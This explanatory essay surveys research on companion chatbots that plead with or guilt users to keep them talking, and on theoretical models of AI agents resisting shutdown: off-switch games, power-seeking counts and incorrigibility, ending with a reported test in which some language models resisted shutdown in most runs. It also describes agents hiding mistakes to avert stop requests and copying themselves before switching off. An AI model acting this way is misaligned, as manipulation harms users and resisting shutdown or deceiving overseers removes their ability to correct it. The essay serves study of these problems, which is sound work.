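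People who use general-purpose assistants for emotional support describe milder versions of the same thing. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study of 18 such users in the United States, several felt that the assistant resisted when they tried to end a session. When one told it to stop asking questions, it replied that it would not bother her any more, and she was exasperated that it still had the last word. Another participant said that reading about manipulative goodbyes in character chatbots had begun to push them away from those platforms.

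Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. After a message in which the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. These messages may not have caused the longer conversations, since someone already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely both to express romantic interest and to stay. The 19 people are also far from typical, because the researchers were looking for cases of harm.

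### Reward, prompt or imitation?

All the companion apps with manipulative replies earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, which could give their makers a reason to maximise engagement, but the audit did not examine how any of them was trained. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps plead with users because of optimisation, developers' prompts or fine-tuning.

They do see a sign of the designers' influence in Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium features at the time. But Flourish may also differ from the other apps in its underlying model, its prompt and its character as a "wellness buddy", and any of these could explain its rate of zero. Chai's result fits poorly with the view that rewards for engagement are the main cause. Of the six companies, only Chai is known to have published a method that marks the last reply of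 every conversation as a failure, yet its app had the lowest rate of the five that produced manipulative replies. The audit does not establish whether Chai still used that method, or what its rate would have been without it.

Another plausible explanation is that chatbots are imitating human writing. Chai's 2023 chatbot was further trained on novels because ordinary conversational data had made its replies bland. A reply that describes grabbing the user's arm, with the action between asterisks, follows a convention of written role-play, and a model could produce it without any reward for keeping users.

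Prompts can have the same effect. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai host large numbers of characters, and the auditors chose from the popular ones on the screen. A character described as jealous will probably behave jealously when the user leaves. Chen and Hiniker's interviews include a case in which a chatbot threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with it. Another user had created the character, which was modelled on a figure with a mental illness from a book the woman did not know. If an app promotes the characters that people talk to most, it could also favour those that are hard to leave, even if the company never trains a model on engagement.

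Prompts are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same character can behave very differently depending on the model behind it. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the same set of companion characters to play and had a simulated user press them towards harmful behaviour. Averaged over conversations of different lengths, the share of conversations in which the model gave in ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43% for Qwen3-32B. Across all ten models, that share rose from 10% after one turn to 28% after seven, so an audit that stops after four exchanges may underestimate the problem. These figures cover 13 kinds of harm, including control and manipulation but also hate speech and self-harm, and they do not isolate goodbyes.

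General assistants also differ, and they can change quickly. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for behaviour that encourages attachment, including tactics to prolong the conversation. The test used 969 opening messages and did not include goodbyes. The rate of violations fell from 67% for Grok-3 to 14% for Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, while three versions of Claude Opus released between February and September 2026 stayed close to 30%. Grok's steep fall suggests that developers have considerable control over such behaviour. But the models differ in their training data, size and safety training as well as their rewards, so the comparison cannot identify which change was responsible.

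Some of what users experience as clinging comes from product design rather than from what a model has learned. Chat software normally replies to every message, so a user who types "stop" gets one more reply. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) finds that companion platforms treat relationships as indefinite by default and have given no deliberate thought to how those relationships end. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that short design cycles may prevent companies from seeing how people fare late in a relationship. It contrasts AI companions with the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet that could grow up, find a partner and move out.

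Meta's test comes closest to isolating the effect of a reward, because its three versions differed only in the weight on Love reactions. It shows that a reward can change how often a chatbot says goodbye. Nobody has published an equivalent test for pleading. One could start with a single language model and make four copies:

- one with no training on rewards
- one trained on Chai's continuation label
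- one trained on the same label, but with every reply to a farewell left out of the training data
- one trained on whether users ask for a new version of the reply

The researchers would send each copy the same farewells, once with a neutral prompt and once with a companion character, and have people classify the replies without knowing which copy wrote them. If imitation is the main cause of pleading, the copy without reward training should plead about as often as the others. If the character is the main cause, the rate should change with the prompt but hardly with the reward. If the continuation label is the main cause, the copy trained on it should plead more than the one trained on requests for a new version, whichever prompt it has. Leaving farewells out of the reward training would show whether a chatbot learns to plead only when rewarded for its replies to goodbyes, or whether a general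 habit of encouraging people to keep talking carries over to them.

The causes may also combine. A model could learn the plea from human writing, playing a character could make the plea more likely, and a reward could then reinforce it. The test would need more than the audit's 200 farewells per app. At a rate of about 30%, comparing two samples of 200 can reliably detect only differences of about 9 percentage points or more, while comparing samples of 2,000 can detect differences of about 3. Training runs also vary by chance, so each copy would need to be trained several times.

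Outside researchers could take an easier first step, because Chai has released its conversation data, models and code. They could train a reward model on the continuation label, then compare its scores for a plain farewell and a plea to stay, each in reply to the same goodbye. If the plea does not score higher, the label is unlikely to be the reason a chatbot learns to beg.

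## When does an agent gain by preventing its own shutdown?

An agent that maximises expected score gains by preventing shutdown whenever its continuation value C exceeds its exit value E. Trained agents may not maximise an expected score, but Thornley (2024) proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that much weaker assumptions lead to the same behaviour.

Thornley models a trained agent that humans can shut down by pressing a button. The agent can try to prevent them from pressing the button, try to get it pressed, or leave it alone. Suppose the agent values its future at 10 if nobody presses the button and at 2 if someone does. These are the agent's own values, which may differ from the scores it received in training.

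| Action | Chance of a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2 |
| Leave alone | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 |

This agent tries to prevent the button press. If the values of the two outcomes were reversed, it would try to cause the press. Preventing the press is worth (0.5 − 0.1) × (C − E) more to the agent than leaving the button alone, so it is neutral only if it values both outcomes equally.

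The theorem itself needs no numerical values. It concerns an agent's preferences between prospects, meaning sets of possible futures with a probability for each, and it assumes six things:

- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- The agent looks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it predicts it would do or get afterwards.
- The agent does not mind tampering with the button as such. Two courses of events that differ only in whether it tampered are equally good to it.
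- If two prospects are equally good to the agent, it does not care how probability is divided between them.
- Its preferences are transitive: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting the one rather than the other.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably choose to prevent a press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers one. Because the agent doesn't mind tampering, it values the future after a press equally whichever action came before, and likewise the future without a press. The three actions therefore differ only in how likely they make each future, so the agent picks the one that makes its preferred future most likely.

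Thornley then looks for a condition that a useful agent could violate. An agent that never looked a step ahead, or didn't care about better odds, would be of little use. Violating transitivity probably wouldn't make the agent easier to shut down. Some proposals for compensating an agent for shutdown violate the condition about available options. The most natural candidate is the condition about tampering, because developers could try to train an agent to dislike tampering.

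### How rare is neutrality?

An agent with no preference about the shutdown button has no reason to tamper with it. Thornley's second theorem implies that a useful agent with complete preferences will seldom lack a preference about the button. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two prospects, it either prefers one or finds them exactly equal.

An agent that prefers to discover more facts compares six short runs, in which it finds from zero to five facts before shutdown, with six long runs that have the same numbers of facts. Since it ranks the long runs strictly, each short run can be exactly as good as at most one of them. The agent can therefore be neutral about at most six of the 36 possible pairs, and in the other 30 it prefers either the shorter or the longer run. In later work, Thornley explores giving up completeness, so that an agent has no preference between runs of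 different lengths.

Tampering with the button takes time and resources in practice, though the first theorem assumes it takes none. A third theorem shows that more patient agents will give up more to influence the button. Suppose the fact-finding agent can either find 50 facts now and then be shut down, or spend this step preventing the shutdown and find 101 facts in the next. With a discount factor of 0.5, those 101 facts are worth 50.5 facts now, so the agent prevents the shutdown. With a factor of 0.9 it would give up as many as 90 facts, and with a factor of 0.1 only 10. A developer could make the agent impatient enough to leave the button alone, but it would then also neglect other work whose benefits come later.

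Training an agent to dislike tampering has a similar weakness. In the example with values of 10 and 2, preventing a press gains the agent 3.2 points over leaving the button alone, so a dislike worth 4 points is enough to deter it. If the agent later finds a project that raises the value of continuing to 20, the gain rises to 7.2 and the dislike no longer deters it. The dislike may also be too narrow. An agent that has learned not to block the button could still mislead people about whether they need to press it, build a decoy button or get another agent to block the real one. Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule this out.

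### When someone asks the agent to stop

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to do anything. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it, but still drop it when told to. Thorstad adds an earlier step to the model, in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. He argues that this request can change the agent's choice in two ways.

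One reason an agent might seek its own shutdown is that it takes a shutdown request as evidence that continuing may be harmful. Suppose the agent values continuing safely at 10, shutting down at 2 and a disaster at −100. If the request convinces it that continuing carries a 10% chance of disaster, continuing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it tries to bring the shutdown about. If the request raises the chance to only 5%, continuing is worth 4.5 and the agent still resists. Thornley's theorem holds in both cases, since the request has changed only the value of continuing. The agent stops resisting only if it believes the warning and cares enough about the disaster. A request made for a mundane reason, such as a limited budget, would hardly change its estimate.

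The other is that the agent may care about the request itself. It might not mind touching the button in general, but object to doing so after a human has asked it to shut down. Such an agent violates the condition about tampering, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Thornley's doubts about trained aversions apply here too, because developers would have to know that the agent's respect for requests is strong and general enough. Thorstad replies that this is a worry only if the agent would otherwise ignore an emphatic warning and cause a catastrophe, which would need a separate argument. They disagree partly because Thornley demands more, wanting assurance that an agent will neither prevent nor cause a shutdown in any situation. Thorstad considers only cases where the agent's actions would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad, and doesn't mind if the agent encourages its own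 shutdown in those cases.

An agent that always obeys requests to stop can still gain by making them less likely. Suppose its future is worth 2 if someone asks it to stop and 10 if nobody does. If hiding a mistake lowers the chance of a request from 0.5 to 0.1, it raises the agent's expected value from 6 to 9.2, just as blocking the button did. The agent will leave that chance alone only if it cares about honesty as well as obedience.

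### Counting reward functions

Thornley's theorems do not show whether agents are more likely to prefer continuing or stopping. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) approach this question by counting. They take an environment with a finite number of states and ask which policy would be best under different reward functions.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor leading to two rooms, A and B, and stay in either one forever. The agent is so patient that only its long-run average reward matters, so it goes wherever the reward per step is highest. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, room A and room B.

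| Off | Room A | Room B | Best place to end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Room B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Room B |

Staying on is best under four of the six assignments. In this model, an agent that has switched off keeps receiving the off state's reward at every step, so being off isn't automatically worth zero. Switching off is usually the worse choice simply because the off state is only one of three states.

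The general proof pairs up reward functions. If a function makes the off state the best place to end up, swapping the rewards of the off state and room A produces a function that makes room A the best. Different functions remain different after the swap, so staying on is best under at least as many functions as switching off. If there is a third place to end up, such as room B, staying on is best under more functions than switching off.

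Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the reward per step that an agent could get from there by acting optimally, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2 and the corridor has a power of 2/3, because an agent in the corridor can choose the room with the higher reward. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. It is therefore best to avoid dying immediately under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual score.

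The result about avoiding shutdown also depends on the agent's patience. It applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. With a discount factor of zero, the agent compares only the off state with the corridor, so each is best for half of the assignments.

The count also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows that the count also depends on how the environment is modeled. Suppose we replace the off state with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. With four such states and two rooms, entering Dreamland is best under two-thirds of reward functions.

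Thorstad argues that this leaves two possibilities. If agents would be drawn to Dreamland, developers could solve the problem by giving them one. If a capable agent would instead see that Dreamland's states are much like being switched off, counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do. A defender of the theorem could reply that useful agents learn goals about the outside world, which distinguish between the rooms but not between ways of counting sheep. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes something about what agents learn that counting states does not establish.

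Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own reward function, not on rearrangements of it. Someone who would help an old woman across the street doesn't become more likely to harm her as the list of possible crimes gets longer. In a 2022 sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli show that agents don't have to be optimal for the tendency to appear. Their decision procedure only needs to be retargetable, meaning that changing its parameters can redirect its choices towards other outcomes. This extends the result to some trained agents, but it still doesn't establish which parameters training will produce.

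### Goals that fit the training equally well

The reward function determines whether an optimal agent should avoid shutdown. Anyone who knows the reward function and the environment can calculate E and C without counting alternatives. But a trained agent may have learned a different goal that led to the same behaviour in training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what such goals would imply in a new situation.

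They assume that the agent learns a goal that can be written as a reward function, and they consider every reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. A reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end would both fit that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

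Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a state it has never visited. It can shut down or move on to other states, which are also all new. Unlike Turner and colleagues, they count the reward for shutting down only once. Suppose that reward is 12 and a room where the agent can stay gives 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 10, so shutting down is better. Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down worth 1 and staying worth 120. Neither state appeared in training, so both reward functions fit the training data equally well.

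If there are n such rooms, every reward function that favours shutdown has n swapped versions that favour staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the functions therefore favour staying on, which is 90% for nine rooms. The true share may be higher, because some functions favour staying on both before and after a swap, such as one that gives a reward of 2 for shutting down and 1 per step for the room.

A swap is certain to work only if the agent's discounted number of visits to the room is greater than 1. Suppose the agent reaches the room k steps later than it could have shut down, and then stays. The discounted number of visits is

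γ^k / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.8, this is greater than 1 for rooms up to 7 steps further away. The limit rises to 21 steps at 0.9 and 458 at 0.99, so a more patient agent has more rooms that could make staying on worthwhile.

The result also requires that rewards are never negative, because an agent that loses points at every step can do better by stopping, as Martin and colleagues proved.

The most contested assumption is that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the goals that fit its training. Thorstad challenges this with the example of a person who finds someone's pet albino snake unattended. If they have learned not to steal, they will leave it alone, even if they have never seen an albino snake before. Similarly, an AI system that has learned what theft is can apply the idea to new cases, and one that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour an unfamiliar request.

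The objection can make a large difference to the estimate. With nine rooms and equal weights, the chance of learning a goal that favours shutdown is at most 10%. If exactly one goal in ten favours shutdown, and training makes each such goal 81 times as likely as each of the others, the chance is 90%.

Krakovna and Kramar call equal likelihood a simplifying assumption and invite others to relax it. The best reply on their behalf is that an agent can learn general ideas without learning the intended ones, as the CoinRun agent did when it generalised from its training to the wrong goal. An agent trained only to finish tasks might likewise keep pursuing that goal when someone wants it to stop. Thorstad agrees that including many shutdown requests in training would be sensible, but denies that the theorem shows how agents trained without them will behave.

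The theorem also does not cover many ordinary interruptions, because it assumes the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. A coding agent that ignores a stop command can usually return to familiar work, and its training constrains how much it values that work.

### Small changes to the environment

Krakovna and Kramar's result concerns an agent in completely unfamiliar surroundings. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) instead ask whether an agent that shuts down will still do so after a small change to its environment.

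The first theorem covers near-optimal agents. Suppose that in the original environment, every policy within ε of the best possible value shuts down after at most N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best possible value shuts down after at most N + 1 steps on average. Two environments are similar if their states give similar rewards and the same actions lead to similar states.

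The theorem also requires that no other state in the new environment be too similar to shutdown. To show why, Gunter and colleagues construct a state in which the agent "plays dead", which looks almost exactly like being off except that the agent has a small chance of leaving at each step. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the agent typically stays for about 1,000 steps and then resumes its activities. They prove that an arbitrarily small change of this kind can cause every near-optimal policy to avoid real shutdown forever.

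Even where the theorem applies, it may guarantee little. The permitted change may be too small to matter in practice, and an agent that eventually shuts down may resist for a while first. For example, adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown at every step is a tiny change that would make any agent shut down after at most a million steps on average, but few people would call that agent safe.

Gunter and colleagues prove a separate theorem that applies to trained systems such as language models. It needs no reward function, because it treats the model as a fixed policy and each token it produces as an action. The states are the model's internal representations of its input, together with facts about the world that the model cannot see. The theorem limits how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as those representations and the environment's responses change. A model that reliably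 shuts down in tests will therefore do so almost as reliably with sufficiently similar inputs, whatever goal it may have learned.

This, too, lets a model resist before it shuts down. It could copy itself to another server and then switch off as requested. Developers can rule this out by counting a shutdown as safe only if the model has left no copies of itself running, but Gunter and colleagues note that this may be hard to measure.

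## When does uncertainty make an agent accept the off switch?

An agent can gain by letting a person stop it if it is trying to do what that person wants and is unsure what that is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this with one agent, one human and one proposed action. The action is worth some amount U to the human, who knows U. The agent receives the same payoff as the human but can only assign probabilities to the possible values of U. It moves first and has three options:

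- Act at once, bypassing the human. The payoff is U.
- Switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- Defer. The agent proposes the action and waits. The human either allows it, for a payoff of U, or switches the agent off, for a payoff of 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A human who makes no mistakes allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is harmful, so an agent that defers gets 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average, 4 more than if it acts at once.

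In general, such a human replaces U with the larger of U and 0. If 𝔼 stands for the average over the agent's own probabilities, the gain from deferring is

Δ = 𝔼[max(U, 0)] − max(𝔼[U], 0).

This gain is never negative. For any U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least 𝔼[U] and at least 0. The gain is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or harmful. The proof assumes that the human knows U and decides correctly, that the human and the agent have the same payoff, and that asking does not reduce it.

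### Refusal as evidence

Acting and deferring lead to different results only if the human says no. For an agent that would otherwise act, the gain can therefore also be written as

Δ = P(no) × (0 − 𝔼[U | no]),

where 𝔼[U | no] is the agent's estimate of the action's value after a refusal. In the example, this is 0.2 × (0 + 20) = 4.

The expression in brackets is E − C, the exit value minus the continuation value, with C estimated given the exit. Before asking, the agent expects 4 points from going ahead. After a refusal it expects −20, so it does better by stopping. Thorstad uses the same effect to argue that an agent might treat a shutdown request as a warning.

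An objective that fixes the reward in advance removes this effect. If the designer assigns 4 points to the action, C is 4 whether or not the human objects, so asking can only reduce the agent's score, as it did for the agent that needed permission to delete files. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar comparison by replacing the human's decision with a random event, such as lightning striking the off switch. Waiting then never beats the better of the other two options, because the interruption provides no information about U.

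A "no" is therefore worth hearing as long as it can lower the agent's estimate of U below zero. Several things can prevent that.

### Mistakes and confidence

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether the action is good or harmful. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

At an error rate of 10%, this is 6.8, well above the 4 points for acting. Once e exceeds one third, the agent does better by acting without permission. At one third, a refused action is still twice as likely to be good as harmful, and its expected value is 0. At 40%, a refused action has an expected value of about +1.8, and the agent would conclude that the refusal was probably a mistake.

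*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs about U and any pattern of human mistakes. The agent needs to know only how likely the action is to be good, its average value when good and when harmful, and the human's error rate in each case. If the human refuses a share f of good actions and allows a share g of harmful ones, deferring in the example is worth 8(1 − f) − 4g. If a careless human allows everything, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting. If an overcautious human stops every harmful action but also refuses 60% of good ones, deferring is worth only 3.2, so the agent has more reason to bypass the overcautious human than the careless one.

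People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means less reliable decisions. With β at 10, the human refuses 27% of good actions and allows 12% of harmful ones, and deferring is worth 5.4. With β at 20, the error rates are 38% and 27%, and deferring is worth 3.9, slightly less than acting.

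For an agent whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

Δ = σ² × 𝔼[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(overruled).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and its slope π′ measures how sharply the human's decisions respond to U. "Overruled" means that the human's choice differs from the agent's best guess. The first term is the benefit from the human's knowledge, which shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. The last term is what the agent would lose if the human overruled it at random. With the example's mean of 4 and standard deviation of 12, and a human who makes no mistakes, the gain is about 3.1. If the standard deviation is 6, the gain falls to 0.9.

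The same happens in the original example as the agent becomes surer that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring, no mistakes | Gain | Error rate above which the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

An agent that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a human, even one who never makes mistakes. If there is any chance that the human will make a mistake, the agent prefers to act without deferring.

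Sometimes people would want an agent not to accept the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on a good model of their preferences can serve them better than one that follows every instruction. But the agent also uses this model to decide when to stop obeying, so the benefit depends on the model being right.

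A designer could try to preserve the agent's incentive to accept the off switch by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the agent more willing to wait for the human but reduced the value it produced for them. The loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from.

### Neth's objections

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that realistic agents will not always defer, even if they are uncertain about human preferences. In one example, an assistant is considering a hotel booking whose value to its client is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly clear answer is worth 40.5. If the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, the assistant does better by booking without asking. The answer might mislead because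 the assistant misheard it, or because the client was lying or self-deceived.

If the assistant's probabilities are reasonable, it loses little by not asking. Neth worries that they may not be. The off-switch game was attractive because the agent would defer even if its designers had not specified human preferences exactly. Once answers can mislead, whether the agent defers depends on the probabilities it started with, and these may be just as hard to specify. A confident agent could carry out an irreversible plan without asking, such as a scheme to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. Neth takes this example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors.

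Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs correctly, so such an agent has no reason to avoid asking. But deferring also commits the agent to accepting the answer. In the running example with an error rate of 40%, deferring is worth 3.2. Hearing the answer and then deciding is worth 4, because the agent would go ahead even after a refusal.

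An agent might even avoid asking if it gives extra weight to the worst case or uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, because it can then prefer not to receive information that might mislead it. Good's theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a sensible agent would not be fully certain.

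These points are less troubling if agents only need to defer most of the time. Neth mainly questions whether we can prove that they always will. Such a proof is possible only under strong assumptions, which may not hold for real agents. The objection about misleading answers seems more serious, because it applies even to an agent that reasons perfectly.

### When the agent can learn elsewhere

In the game, the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources could give the agent a reason to disable its off switch, investigate, and then decide. In the running example, deferring to a human with a 10% error rate is worth 6.8 points. If the agent could instead study the human's past behaviour and learn for certain whether the action is good, it would expect 8 points, so it would gain 1.2 points by disabling the switch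 and investigating first.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* states the difficulty more generally. An agent may let people shut it down if it believes they know more about its ideal goal than it does, but it may do still better by observing them to learn that goal. Once it has learned all it can, a refusal no longer changes its estimate. That may do little harm if the agent has learned people's preferences correctly, but if it has reached the wrong conclusion, people can no longer correct it by saying no.

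### A wrong model of what people want

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can produce an agent that a human cannot correct by refusing.

In Carey's example, a safe action earns 1 point. A risky action earns either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, the agent's program contains a sign error that makes it read −50 as +54. The faulty agent is still uncertain, but only about whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than the 1 point for the safe action and the 0 for shutting down, so nothing the human says can change its choice.

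The error causes a 50-point loss in one case out of twenty, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. The human can never earn more than 2 points in this game, so the average is negative whatever instructions they give. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores it.

Carey then considers an agent hard-coded to obey the command. The human can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys. This earns 1 point from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the agent can avoid the state in which the command works, the faulty version does so and the average is negative again. Carey also tests compensating the agent for shutdown, which helps in only some versions of the game.

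The theorems about deference do not cover this case because they assume the agent has the correct probabilities. The example shows that uncertainty protects people only from errors the agent considers possible. It can't show how often such failures would happen, because the error rate and the size of the loss are invented. A shutdown button is meant for situations where other safeguards have failed, including those where the model of human preferences is faulty.

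### When each side has private information

An agent may also know things its supervisor does not. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the example of a software agent that has read a codebase and knows of possible failures the human cannot see.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. In one example, an agent has code for deleting the human's files. The agent knows whether the code is for an old or a new operating system, but only the human knows which system is running. The four combinations of code and system are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is always worth 0.

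| Human's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks but cannot say which code it has. On version 1.0 the human expects to lose 1 point by approving, and refuses. On version 2.0 the human expects to gain 2 and approves. The average payoff is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. If the agent did ask about old code, the human would refuse on version 1.0, the system on which that code works. The refusal would be rational given what the human knows, but the agent would correctly see it as a mistake.

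The agent can always defer without lowering the payoff if the human knows everything the agent knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the agent defer less, and so can giving the agent less information. The first effect appears in a variant with three versions of the operating system. If the human cannot distinguish version 1.0 from 1.1, the human should approve only on version 2.0 and the agent should always ask, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the human can tell all three apart, the best strategy is for the agent to run one type of code without asking and ask only about the other, which raises the average payoff to 4/3.

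They prove that more communication can have the same effect. In the invented example below, the agent knows whether it has code X, Y or Z, the human knows which of four systems is running, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| Human's system | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If the agent can't describe the code, it should always ask. The human approves only on system 4, and the average payoff is 2.5. If the agent can attach one of two labels to its request, it should use them to distinguish X from Y and run Z without asking, for an average of 3.25. Asking about Z as well would mean giving it the same label as another type of code, which would lower the average to 3.17 at best. With three labels, the agent can identify every type and should again always ask, for an average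 of 3.58. In this example, the agent therefore defers less with limited communication than with either none or full communication.

These strategies give the human the highest expected payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff in the model may leave out some of what people care about, so an agent that maximises it by avoiding shutdown could still be a problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a scheme that avoids these reversals whatever each side knows, even if the human sometimes chooses wrongly. It also shows that neither an agent's responsiveness to human intervention nor good outcomes guarantees the other.

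### People who cannot choose

A refusal may also be hard to interpret because the person has no settled preference. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people who judge options by several standards that they cannot combine into one. Suppose an action scores +10 for convenience and −20 for privacy. Someone who has to answer yes or no might give convenience a weight of w and privacy a weight of 1 − w, and approve if 10w − 20(1 − w) is positive, which requires w to be above two-thirds. If the weight they use varies between 0.6 and 0.75, they will sometimes approve and sometimes refuse the same action.

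An agent that assumes a single, fixed preference will treat these changes as errors. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring is never the best option for such an agent if it also relies on one estimate of the person's preferences and ignores its uncertainty. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent learned from 30 noisy choices, and an agent that learned only a single best estimate never deferred. They conclude that agents need to keep track of their uncertainty, even if only approximately.

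One proposal is to allow for incomplete preferences. People could answer that two options are incomparable, and the agent would learn several utilities instead of one. If the person is otherwise rational, no other choice by the agent is clearly better than deferring. But acting without permission may not be clearly worse, so this result is weaker than in the original game, where deferring was the best option for an uncertain agent. If the person also makes mistakes, whether the agent should defer depends on the case.

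The proposal would change how developers collect data. People who compare chatbot replies usually have to choose one, so a firm preference and a toss-up are recorded the same way. More accurate data would make refusals easier to interpret, but would not give an agent a reason to defer once it had nothing left to learn. Asking also takes people's time. Benavoli and colleagues show that if asking reduces utility at all, an agent without uncertainty always avoids supervision, even by a perfectly rational human.

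For shutdown commands, they therefore suggest a rule that does not depend on the agent's uncertainty about its task. The agent would rank obeying the command above any amount of success at its task, and would compare options by task success only when they were equally obedient. It would then obey a human's refusal even if it was certain that the human was wrong. Benavoli and colleagues find that an agent may fail to learn this priority from examples of people's choices, so designers would have to build it in.

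## What do language-model agents do when told to stop?

Developers can tell an agent in its prompt that a shutdown command takes priority over its task. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study, which Thorstad summarises. They asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

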